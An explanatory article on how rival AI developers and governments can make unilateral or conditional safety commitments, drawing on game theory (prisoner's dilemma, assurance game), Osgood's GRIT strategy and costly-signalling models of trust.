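# Unilateral and conditional safety commitments between rival AI developers and states

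## What makes a safety commitment unilateral or conditional?

In artificial intelligence (AI) development, a safety commitment is a promise by a company or government to train more capable systems more slowly, to stop training them for a time, or to let outsiders inspect work it would otherwise keep private. A commitment is unilateral if the actor says "we will stop" and begins to do so without waiting for any rival to agree, and conditional if the actor says "we will stop if you do".

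Whether a safety commitment is unilateral or conditional determines who bears the risk while the other side decides. A company that stops building on its own may lose customers and its technical lead to a competitor. A company that promises to stop only after its competitor does avoids that risk, but if the competitor has made the same promise, each waits for the other and both keep building.

### Classifying commitments

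Four questions sort most promises of this kind:

- Does the promise depend on what rivals do?
- Does it depend on what an AI model can do?
- Must the condition hold before restraint begins, or does its failure end restraint that has already begun?
- Can the promisor withdraw at will?

Two terms from contract law help describe conditional commitments. A condition precedent must hold before the promised restraint begins ("I will stop once you stop"). A condition subsequent ends restraint that has already begun ("I have stopped, and will resume if you do not follow"). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply set safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. The examples below are invented.

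| Form | Example | Depends on rivals? | Depends on a model's capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | "We will train no larger model before next July, whatever other companies do." | No | No |
| If-then | "If a model of ours can break into a bank's network unaided, we will not release it until our safeguards pass an outside test." | No | Yes |
| Condition precedent | "We will halt training on the day our largest competitor halts." | Yes, before restraint begins | No |
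| Condition subsequent | "We halted training this morning, and will restart in ninety days if our largest competitor has not halted." | Yes, for restraint to continue | No |
| Mixed | "If a model of ours reaches that level we will stop, unless a competitor has already released one like it." | Yes | Yes |

The ninety-day halt begins unilaterally, but whether it continues is conditional. The party that commits to it takes a limited risk of ninety days of a rival's progress, plus the time needed to catch up afterward.

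Any of the promises in the five rows may be easy or hard to take back. A company can revise a policy on its own website in an afternoon, while a treaty or a statute takes longer to undo. Even states cannot bind themselves completely. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that decision makers cannot bind their successors, because minds change and new leaders come to power. Similarly, in the model of two competing AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that has paused can resume at any moment. A promise that its maker can drop at will is implicitly conditional, whatever its wording. For example, the company's commitment to its July deadline depends on its rivals if it would abandon the deadline as soon as a competitor pulled ahead.

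"Conditional" thus has two meanings, which public debate often confuses. A condition can concern the technology and public consent, as in the *Statement on Superintelligence* published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The statement, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. A condition can also concern a rival's behaviour. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a "conditional commitment device" in which one player credibly commits to cooperate if the other cooperates. If a rival races ahead, an if-then commitment stays in force, while a commitment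 that depends on rivals lapses or never starts.

### The fear of slowing down alone

Frontier developers and governments make these commitments. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments can restrain the developers on their own territory and bargain with other governments about doing so.

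A developer's fear is largely commercial. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm that stands still loses income as the other advances. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a report of July 2026, describes a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from easing off alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly describes a race among actors who "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down but would lose their gains to whoever overtook them. The qualification matters because rivals cannot tell from a company's statement whether it would really stop, and have to guess.

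Governments stand to lose power as well as money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) states the objection that a government that restrains its domestic industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised this objection to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that shortly after the statement appeared, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

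### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether such fears make restraint impossible or only risky depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other would restrain itself. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each case. In both models, developers A and B choose at the same time whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

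In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

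Racing has the higher expected payoff for A however confident A is that B will hold back. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. A expects 4*p* from holding back and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from racing. Racing is ahead by 2 − *p*, which is still 1 when A is certain that B will hold back. For A to prefer restraint, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of meeting the same rival repeatedly. Jervis notes that if the game repeats indefinitely, each player would willingly give up the power to defect so long as the others lost it too. An enforceable "we will stop if you do" is therefore a sensible promise in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a bare "we will stop" leaves A worse off than racing would.

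The assurance game changes only the payoff for racing against a restrained rival. That payoff is now 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner would still face the danger of a system it could not control.

| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither would abandon it. But mutual racing is also stable, because a side that stops alone reduces its payoff from 2 to 0. The game is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

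Here A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B's restraint. A expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed two thirds. An actor that sincerely prefers mutual restraint will still race if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent.

In practice neither side knows which table describes the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model this by supposing that a rival may be either "normal" (trustworthy), with assurance-game preferences, or "bad", always taking the aggressive action. Trust is the probability that the rival is normal. With the payoffs above, their formula gives the same cutoff of two thirds, and trust has to reach it on both sides. If everyone knows that A is trustworthy but A doubts B, then A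 races, and B foresees this and races too. Trust above two thirds may still not be enough, because a trustworthy rival can race out of fear. If A thinks B is 80 per cent likely to be trustworthy, and that a trustworthy B is only 80 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that B holds back is 64 per cent, just under the cutoff.

Moving first can lower the trust A needs in order to hold back. Suppose B sees A's move before choosing. If A races, B races too, and A gets 2. If A holds back, a trustworthy B also holds back because it prefers 4 to 3, while an exploitative B races and gets 5. Restraint now gives A an expected payoff of 4 times its trust in B, compared with a certain 2 from racing, so the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. B needs no trust because it has already seen A hold back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow for the possibility that a rival misreads the move. With these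 payoffs, if B mistakes one restrained move in four for racing, A's threshold returns to two thirds. Charles Osgood's GRIT, a procedure of small, announced first steps, relies on moves that a rival can see, and *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) works out when a risky first step can itself create trust.

"I will stop once you stop" puts its maker in B's comfortable position. If both sides insist on it, nobody takes A's.

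### How much depends on the payoffs

The two-thirds figure depends on the payoffs used here. Jervis thought the harm from being exploited, represented here by the payoff of 0 for lone restraint, contributes more to the problem than anything else. If that payoff is 1 instead, because a developer has enough of a lead to survive a rival's cheating, the threshold for simultaneous moves drops to one half. Jervis's own example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme believed the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union gain a lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

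Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it could bring war, loss of control over the system, or the collapse of the winner's own political order. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its victim (reading their table in the only order that makes it a trust dilemma). With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice once the chance of the rival's restraint exceeds one in nine. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and so builds. If avoiding the worst outcome is all that counts, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. The two thresholds differ almost entirely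 because they rest on different assumptions about how dangerous the race itself is.

The formal models are less definite than Axios, which calls the laboratories' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues give racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and vary how harmful the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, and how much the winner gains. Both states pause when the harm is great enough. When it is small, and especially when the states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this region. An assurance game lies between these two regions, as does a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

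Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division with a different model. Their firms choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. For two firms level with each other and with safety, pacing is at least as good for them as racing when the effective rate of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. This threshold is the profit growth that each firm gives up by moving at safety's speed. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at high risk only pacing is, and at intermediate risk both are, as in the assurance game.

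*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that theorists needed better models of how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority. A single simultaneous choice does leave out most of what negotiators work with, such as time to observe and respond. The two games are most useful for asking what a given rival wants.

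### The security dilemma and reciprocity

That question is hard to answer from the outside, because self-protection and aggression can look alike. Jervis defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. This can happen even when no state wants to exploit another. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw an offensive weapon, and often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to British ships. Katzke and Futerman expect the same problem with superintelligence. An American project to protect democracies from an authoritarian rival would look to China and Russia like a threat to their nuclear deterrents, and might provoke an attack on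 the data centres.

States and companies that want to cooperate must decide how closely to match each other's concessions. Robert Keohane, in International Organization (1986), distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners may be a whole group, and they reciprocate largely out of a sense of obligation, without insisting on strict equivalence. A developer that halts training on the day its competitor halts is practising specific reciprocity. Publishing safety methods and expecting others in the industry to do the same at some point is an example of diffuse reciprocity.

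Keohane found that specific and diffuse reciprocity each have weaknesses. For AI developers, specific reciprocity requires agreement on what counts as equal, and a month's pause affects the leader differently from a company six months behind. Diffuse reciprocity avoids that haggling but leaves the generous party exposed for longer. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that when one party acts before the other, the first risks exploitation and has to trust the second.

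## How can small unilateral steps start cooperation?

A first mover needs less trust if its first move is small. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood built on this idea a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces and carries out a series of small friendly steps, invites its rival to answer, and takes larger steps if the rival does. Osgood proposed it for the United States and the Soviet Union. *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987) describes the deadlock between them as a waiting game in which each tried to do nothing while forcing the other to make concessions. Two AI developers that have each promised to stop once the other stops are in the same position.

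Osgood took the arms race as his model. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports that he told a disarmament group that every move in the Cold War brought a corresponding military reaction, and that he found hope in how readily each side copied the other. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) describes deliberate escalation as a series of gradually increasing steps that one side starts on its own and that push the opponent to reply in kind. GRIT uses the same pattern to de-escalate. *Unilateral Initiatives* (Horowitz, 1965) quotes Mulford Sibley, another advocate of such steps, who made a similar argument. He said that no agreement had created the arms race, so he asked whether unilateral acts could work as well for peace as they had for war.

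The parallel between arms races and peace initiatives is incomplete, because a state that ignores its rival's new missiles becomes less safe, while a state that ignores its rival's restraint may become safer without giving anything up. A state that starts a peace initiative therefore has to give its rival a reason to respond, which an arms race already provides.

### Osgood's rules

Both governments had already tried friendly gestures, mostly without result. In an earlier article, *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), Osgood blamed how they were made. The gestures were not part of any consistent policy, and each government used its own as ammunition in the Cold War. Neither side announced its gestures in advance or said what response it hoped for. Most of GRIT's rules address these faults.

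The initiator first works out what it can safely risk. Under the first two of the ten rules in the 1983 article, no step may reduce its capacity for devastating nuclear retaliation or cripple its ability to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of suitable size. Osgood regarded the retaliatory force as a secure base from which to take limited risks, so long as it was no larger than deterrence required. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that the ten criteria Osgood published in 1980 emphasize protecting the initiator against a rival's defection much more than his original criteria did.

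Next the initiator announces a general policy of reducing tension. It has to make the change of policy complete and obvious because, in Osgood's view, people cannot respond to threats and promises at the same time, and each destroys the credibility of the other. It then announces each step in advance and identifies it as part of the policy. Advance notice makes the step less of a shock and helps the rival interpret it. The first step also must not be large or abrupt, because the rival might become more aggressive if it thinks the initiator has lost confidence in its own strength.

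Each announcement includes an invitation to respond. Osgood's advice on how specific to make it seems to have shifted. In 1961 he faulted earlier gestures for leaving the possible responses unstated, but in 1983 he warned that specifying the exact form and size of a response turns the invitation into a demand, with an implied threat if the rival refuses. The working definition in The Harvard Crimson may reconcile the two positions. It describes an initiative as a peaceful act that also offers "a template for equivalent activities on the other side", so the initiator shows what a response could look like but accepts others. One example in the talk was converting the American early-warning system to work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

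The initiator then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and keeps taking steps for a considerable period even if the rival doesn't respond. Osgood admitted that this angered most military men. The initiator chooses steps that are unambiguous and easy to verify, since rivals who suspect each other also tend to be secretive. It also varies the steps to avoid weakening itself in any one area or cornering the rival by pressing repeatedly on the same point. Osgood advised starting where tension was lowest and moving gradually toward where it was highest.

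If the rival reciprocates, the initiator takes larger risks in later steps. If not, it continues with steps of about the same size. Each announced step in GRIT is therefore a unilateral commitment, because the initiator will take it whatever the rival does, but the growth of the steps is conditional.

In a hypothetical application of the procedure, an AI developer announces in January that it wants to ease the race between laboratories. It promises to let outside assessors examine its safety tests in March, and to begin a two-week pause in May during which it will not use its newest model to develop more capable ones. It invites competitors to respond however they choose, and keeps both promises on schedule. The next pause lasts four weeks if a competitor opens its own tests to outsiders, and two weeks again if nobody responds.

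A developer has no equivalent of a nuclear deterrent, and the closest substitute is probably its ability to catch up. Osgood's limit on risk would then mean that a developer must not delay so long that it could no longer catch up. The limit would apply to the total as well as to each delay, since ten two-week delays add up to twenty weeks.

### Tricks, weakness and the fixed bad image

Osgood began his explanation of hostility with what he called psycho-logic, the tendency to process ideas that agree in tone more easily than ideas that clash. His evidence came from experiments in which people produced combinations such as "tall and strong" much more quickly than "tall but weak". He extended this to international relations, arguing that people who see their own side as kind and fair conclude that the other must be cruel and unfair, and find an act reasonable when their side does it but outrageous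 when the other does. He recalled that in the 1960s many Americans found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a communist trick. The sentence experiments alone cannot show that psycho-logic shapes a foreign ministry's decisions.

Osgood argued that fear makes the problem worse. As anxiety rises, people fall back on their most habitual responses and struggle to think of alternatives just when they most need them. GRIT therefore begins with steps that lower tension and leaves difficult bargaining for later. Osgood also held that immediate, concrete rewards change behaviour more than remote or symbolic ones, which favours an act on a known date over a speech about shared interests. According to the Crimson, he insisted that others would misunderstand words until deeds clarified them.

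A suspicious rival can dismiss a single friendly act as a trick, meant to lower its guard or win applause, or as a sign of weakness. Suspicion of a trick is harder to maintain when the initiator repeatedly takes small losses and asks for nothing specific in return, because a trick has to benefit the initiator at some point. Retaliatory power is supposed to rule out weakness as the explanation. If the initiator could hit back, and does respond to attacks, it is not obviously giving way because it has no choice.

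Osgood also thought that nothing made an opponent more conciliatory than its own voluntary act of reciprocating. A government that chooses to return a favour has to explain the choice to itself and its public, and it cannot say it was forced. This is one reason for the rule against demands, since a concession made under pressure would lose the effect.

But a rival whose view of the other side is fixed enough can explain away repeated concessions too. In *Reply*, Collins (1999) defended his earlier argument that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had used something like GRIT in the late 1980s, perhaps without knowing it. Yet he found that the Reagan administration seemed intent on accepting Soviet concessions without returning them, believing that its own tough negotiating had produced them. To a rival who thinks this way, each new concession is more proof that toughness works, so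 repetition strengthens the belief that Osgood expected it to weaken.

Osgood had two answers to the worry that a rival would not be persuaded. The first was that even modest gestures had changed attitudes. In his 1961 talk, he argued that a Soviet gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, followed by President Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had ended, had markedly changed the "editorial images" of both countries. But a change in how newspapers portrayed the two countries does not show that officials changed their minds. His other answer did not depend on persuading leaders. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* assumed that if the steps continued long enough, public opinion at home and abroad would force the rival to reciprocate.

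Horowitz doubted this. He argued that workers in weapons factories depended on the arms race for their living, so peace initiatives might frighten them more than the Cold War did. He also pointed to the public's nationalism in both world wars, and accused the advocates of unilateral initiatives of trying to impose extreme rationality on an extremely irrational situation. That charge is somewhat unfair to Osgood, who assumed people would be irrational and designed his rules accordingly. The point about livelihoods is stronger, because none of the ten rules gives anything to the people who would lose out if the initiatives succeeded. In AI, the people who profit from the race may not all oppose slowing it. Employees and investors profit from faster development, yet many employees signed the July 2026 petition to slow it.

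A rival that is neither stubborn nor suspicious of a leader's aims may still hesitate because it doubts the leader can carry them out. Jason Ralph, a critic of Collins, argued that American officials hesitated more for this reason than because they doubted Gorbachev's aims. Collins replied that Gorbachev had made major concessions before Soviet military doctrine formally changed, and asked how influential such doubters had been. Still, the worry is reasonable in principle. A rival may believe that the present leader is sincere but fear the next one, as Jervis's observation about successors suggests. Carrying out steps on schedule shows that a leader can deliver now, but it reveals much less about who will be in charge in two years.

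### Appeasement, disarmament and tit-for-tat

GRIT differs from appeasement, although military critics tended to see it as giving in. A government that appeases an adversary grants its demands in the hope of satisfying it. Under GRIT, the initiator chooses the steps itself, keeps its power to retaliate, and does not enlarge the steps until the rival responds. The two could still look alike to outsiders if the initiator happened to choose something its rival had been demanding, which is another reason to vary the steps and announce the policy behind them.

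Horowitz distinguished unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament and unilateral arms limitation systems. Unilateral disarmament is the rapid and total dismantling of a military establishment, or at least of its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Its supporters accept the military risk because they think a continued build-up is more dangerous. In a unilateral arms limitation system, a country restricts its own forces, discloses information about them, and often states publicly what it will do if others take advantage. That statement makes its restraint a commitment with a condition subsequent, meaning that a later event can end it. Horowitz considered an initiative genuine only if no demand for reciprocal action came before or after it.

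Tit-for-tat is more similar to GRIT, since both start with cooperation and respond to exploitation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous through computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The two strategies differ in how they treat a rival that is already hostile.

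| Strategy | Announced in advance? | If the rival does not respond | What the initiator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeasement | Not necessarily | May concede more | Whatever the rival has not demanded |
| Unilateral disarmament | Usually | Disarms anyway | Little or no military force |
| Tit-for-tat | No | Stops cooperating at once | Full freedom to retaliate |
| GRIT | Yes, step by step | Continues with steps of similar size | Enough force to retaliate |

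Suppose two players are both using tit-for-tat and both raced in the last round. Each copies the other, so both race in every later round, even if both would now prefer restraint. A player using GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction) would announce a small act of restraint, carry it out, and repeat it, which gives the other player restraint to copy.

Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. Suppose both players in the earlier assurance game are holding back, and B misreads one of A's restrained moves as racing. B races in the next round while A holds back. In the round after that, A copies B's racing and B copies A's restraint, and they keep alternating. Each gets 3 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 each would get if both always raced. B might not have misread the move if A had announced it beforehand.

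A player that persists with GRIT can eventually lose more than one that plays tit-for-tat. In the same game, a player that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 2, so tit-for-tat loses 2 in its opening round against a rival that always races, and nothing after that. If a GRIT step puts one tenth as much at stake, the GRIT player loses 0.2 each time the rival ignores it. After ten unanswered steps it has lost as much as the tit-for-tat player, and it loses more with each further one. But a round of full mutual restraint is worth 2 more than a round of mutual racing, so one such round would make up for all ten unanswered steps. This arithmetic assumes that losses shrink in proportion to the step. It does not show how long an initiator should persist, and Osgood's "considerable period" does not specify this either.

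### Laboratory evidence

Osgood acknowledged that most experiments with GRIT had taken place in psychology laboratories. Svenn Lindskold, the psychologist who did most of this work, reviewed the relevant research in Psychological Bulletin in 1978 and concluded that it generally supported the proposal. In the usual experiment, a student repeatedly plays a game such as the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent whose choices and messages the experimenter has fixed in advance. This lets the experimenter change one element of the strategy while keeping the others the same.

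Lindskold's 1979 experiment varied the order of moves in a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated player. A subject who moved second could see the simulated player cooperate and then safely choose whether to return the cooperation or exploit it, but a subject who moved first had to rely on the other player's word and risk being exploited. Later studies examined whether GRIT works differently on habitual cooperators and habitual competitors (1983) and which parts of the initiator's messages matter (1986).

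Another experiment tested how an initiator should respond to hostile acts before it becomes conciliatory. Subjects could impose a penalty on an opponent, which retaliated with an equal penalty, a five-point penalty, a twenty-point penalty, or not at all. The opponent then began sending honest promises to cooperate. In the first block of these trials, subjects who had received equal penalties cooperated more than those who had received five-point or twenty-point penalties. This supports Osgood's advice to keep responses proportionate.

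The advantage did not last, and the experimenters thought this was probably because their simulated opponent never retaliated when a subject exploited its promised cooperation. The experiment favours proportionate retaliation over a mismatched response, but it does not establish that retaliation works better than patience, because the opponent that had never retaliated was not significantly less effective than the one that had retaliated equally. It also suggests that promises lose their effect if they can be exploited without consequence.

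These results do not transfer easily to governments or companies. Students playing for points have no history of hostility with the opponent and lose little if they trust wrongly. The programmed opponent follows a fixed policy, while a government or company has to defend its policy to a legislature or board and can change it halfway through. The games also have only two players, so they cannot reproduce a case where two AI developers exchange steps while a third keeps racing and gains on both. The experiments are evidence that announced, repeated cooperation can change how people behave in a simple conflict, but weaker evidence of how often it would work between laboratories or states.

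### A rival that pockets the steps

A purely exploitative rival understands the initiator correctly but accepts each concession, gives nothing back and waits for the next. Osgood replied that every option in the nuclear age carries risk, including doing nothing while tension is high, and that under GRIT the risk "comes in small packages". Because the initiator does not take larger steps without a response, the rival can collect only a series of small gains.

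The reply works against a rival that exploits from the start, but a patient rival is harder to deal with. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that nothing in GRIT ensures that actors who reciprocate on minor issues will prove trustworthy when the stakes are higher. Each successful round raises the stakes and, with them, the temptation to cheat. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a rival's full restraint is worth 1, and exploiting a step one tenth that size would be worth only 0.1. A rival could return ten small favours sincerely or in order to exploit a larger step later, and the initiator could not tell which from the favours alone.

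This objection has some force for AI, where a rival might match the publication of safety tests but refuse to match a delay in training. The initiator can limit the danger by enlarging its steps slowly and by stopping at the limit set by the first rules, beyond which it could no longer protect itself. Because of that limit, GRIT cannot bring two rivals to the deepest forms of restraint unless they have found some other protection by the time they reach it. Verification could provide some protection, and Osgood hoped that early, low-risk steps would gradually reduce resistance to it.

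Accepting concessions without returning them can also hurt the side that does it, although the harm may come later. Collins argued that Washington's competitive approach helps explain why Russians felt betrayed by the West in the 1990s. Extreme politicians exploited that feeling, and moderates then had to oppose NATO expansion and delay ratification of the START II arms treaty. He quotes the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov, who wrote that the West saw Russia's policy as a series of concessions and soon took it for granted. A government has a reason to return concessions now if it expects to need its rival's cooperation later. This reason is much weaker for an AI developer that expects one decisive victory, since it may think it won't need its rivals' cooperation afterwards.

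Horowitz concluded that unilateral initiatives become more feasible once negotiations are under way, and might even have to wait until the rivals had settled some of their more immediate disputes. Clinton St. Quarterly attributes nearly the opposite view to Osgood, that initiatives might give negotiations the momentum they otherwise lack. Both can be right at different stages. A developer can open its safety tests to outsiders without a competitor's permission, and doing so may make talks easier. A long halt in training comes much closer to the limit of what it can risk alone, so it would want an agreement and some way of checking it before going further.

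## How costly must a step be to be believed?

A developer that opens its safety tests to outsiders wants its rivals to conclude that it is trustworthy, but they learn almost nothing if an exploitative developer would have done the same. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built his theory of reassurance on costly signals, which are acts that would hurt an exploitative actor more than a trustworthy one. He found that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The potential loss must also be small enough for a trustworthy actor to risk while it still doubts its rival.

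### How a step changes trust

Suppose B puts the chance that A is trustworthy at 0.4. In the assurance game described earlier, B holds back only if that chance exceeds two thirds, so B races. A then takes a step that trustworthy actors take 90 per cent of the time and exploitative ones 20 per cent. Out of 100 actors like A, 40 are trustworthy and 36 of them take the step, while 60 are exploitative and 12 of them take it. Of the 48 that take it, 36 are trustworthy, so B should raise its estimate to 0.75.

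The table repeats the calculation for steps that exploitative actors find easier to take.

| Trustworthy actors take the step | Exploitative actors take the step | Trust if A takes it | Trust if A does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.43 | 0.25 |

For a step to raise trust from 0.4 to two thirds, trustworthy actors must be three times as likely to take it as exploitative ones. If trustworthy actors take it 90 per cent of the time, exploitative ones must take it no more than 30 per cent. The last column shows how much trust an actor loses by refusing a step that rivals expect. An exploitative actor that knows this has a reason to take the step, which makes the step less informative.

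Small steps might add up to a large one. If trustworthy actors take each step 90 per cent of the time and exploitative ones 60 per cent, three steps raise trust to 0.50, then 0.60, then 0.69, just over the threshold. But this holds only if each step is independent evidence, so that an exploitative actor that took the first is no more likely than other exploitative actors to take the second. The patient rival in Wheeler's objection to GRIT violates that assumption, because it takes all three steps to exploit a larger one later.

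In the extreme case, every actor that takes the first step also takes the next two. The later steps then add no evidence, so trust should stay at 0.50, which is below the threshold. B makes a mistake if it counts them as separate evidence and holds back.

### How large the first step must be

The percentages above are assumptions, whereas Kydd's model derives such behaviour from what each kind of actor stands to gain. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents the model as a two-round game. Both players choose at the same time, see what the other did, and choose again. The first-round payoffs equal the second-round payoffs multiplied by a number, here called *s*, so a small *s* means a small first step.

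Suppose an exploitative actor has the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a trustworthy actor has those from the assurance game, and each side's trust in the other is 0.4. Suppose also that each side takes restraint in the first round as proof that the other is trustworthy, and racing as proof that it is exploitative.

- An exploitative actor that races at once expects 3.2*s* in the first round and 2 in the second, when its rival no longer holds back. If it imitates a trustworthy actor, it expects only 1.6*s* at first but 3.2 afterward, because it can then exploit any rival that trusts it. It prefers to race at once only if *s* is above 0.75.
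- A trustworthy actor expects 1.6*s* + 2.8 if it holds back in the first round and 2.4*s* + 2 if it races. It prefers to hold back if *s* is below 1.

The first step therefore separates the two kinds of actor only if its stakes are between 75% and 100% of the later stakes. A trustworthy actor takes that risk even when its trust is well below two thirds, because learning which kind of actor it faces will help it in the second round. A step one tenth the size of the next, like the GRIT steps in the earlier arithmetic, is far below this range, so an exploiter would take it too and wait to exploit the larger one.

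In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, which Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd claimed that states that only want security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" if they find the right signals. This is true with the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to present the model, where lower trust calls for a smaller first step. With the payoffs used here, it is true only when trust is at least about 0.29. Below that, any step big enough to expose an exploiter is too risky for a trustworthy actor to take.

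The results differ because the two versions assume different gains from being trusted. In Yoder and Haynes's version, the trustworthy actor and the exploiter gain equally. Here the exploiter gains more, going from 2 to 5 while the trustworthy actor goes from 2 to 4. An AI race may be closer to this second case, or have a much larger gap between the two gains, if the winner gets a lasting advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) similarly warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an aggressive state might bide its time if the later prize is large enough.

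### Starting small, but not too small

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models the same problem in business partnerships. Two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and separately decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the only equilibrium that satisfies a strong condition on renegotiation, they start small, so early betrayals do little damage. Rising stakes also make the future more important, which gives an impatient partner more reason to cooperate.

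In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) looked for the best way to divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They assumed that some people cooperate on principle if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same. In earlier sessions, where a computer set the division at random, pairs earned most when about one third of the total was at stake in the first round. If too much is left for the second round, cooperating in the first risks too little to be a credible signal. When subjects proposed the division themselves, they moved toward the same split and earned more from it than subjects who had it imposed by the computer. This may be because proposing a sensible division is itself a signal, but Andreoni and colleagues left this open.

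If one third of the total comes in the first round, the first step is half as large as the second. This ratio is below the range calculated above, which is unsurprising because the payoffs and players differ, but both results imply that a step's size relative to the next one matters. A two-week pause followed by a four-week pause keeps to the one-half ratio. If a developer uses a two-week pause to persuade a competitor to join a year-long halt, the ratio is one to twenty-six, and the competitor has good reason to doubt that the short pause shows much.

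### Do people respond as the model predicts?

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, who played the two-round game for money. Players knew whether their own payoffs were trustworthy or exploitative, but knew only the odds that the other player was trustworthy (one third, one half or two thirds). First-round stakes ranged from one fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

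As expected, a cooperative first move was stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85 per cent of them, but many trustworthy players were unwilling to take the risk. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

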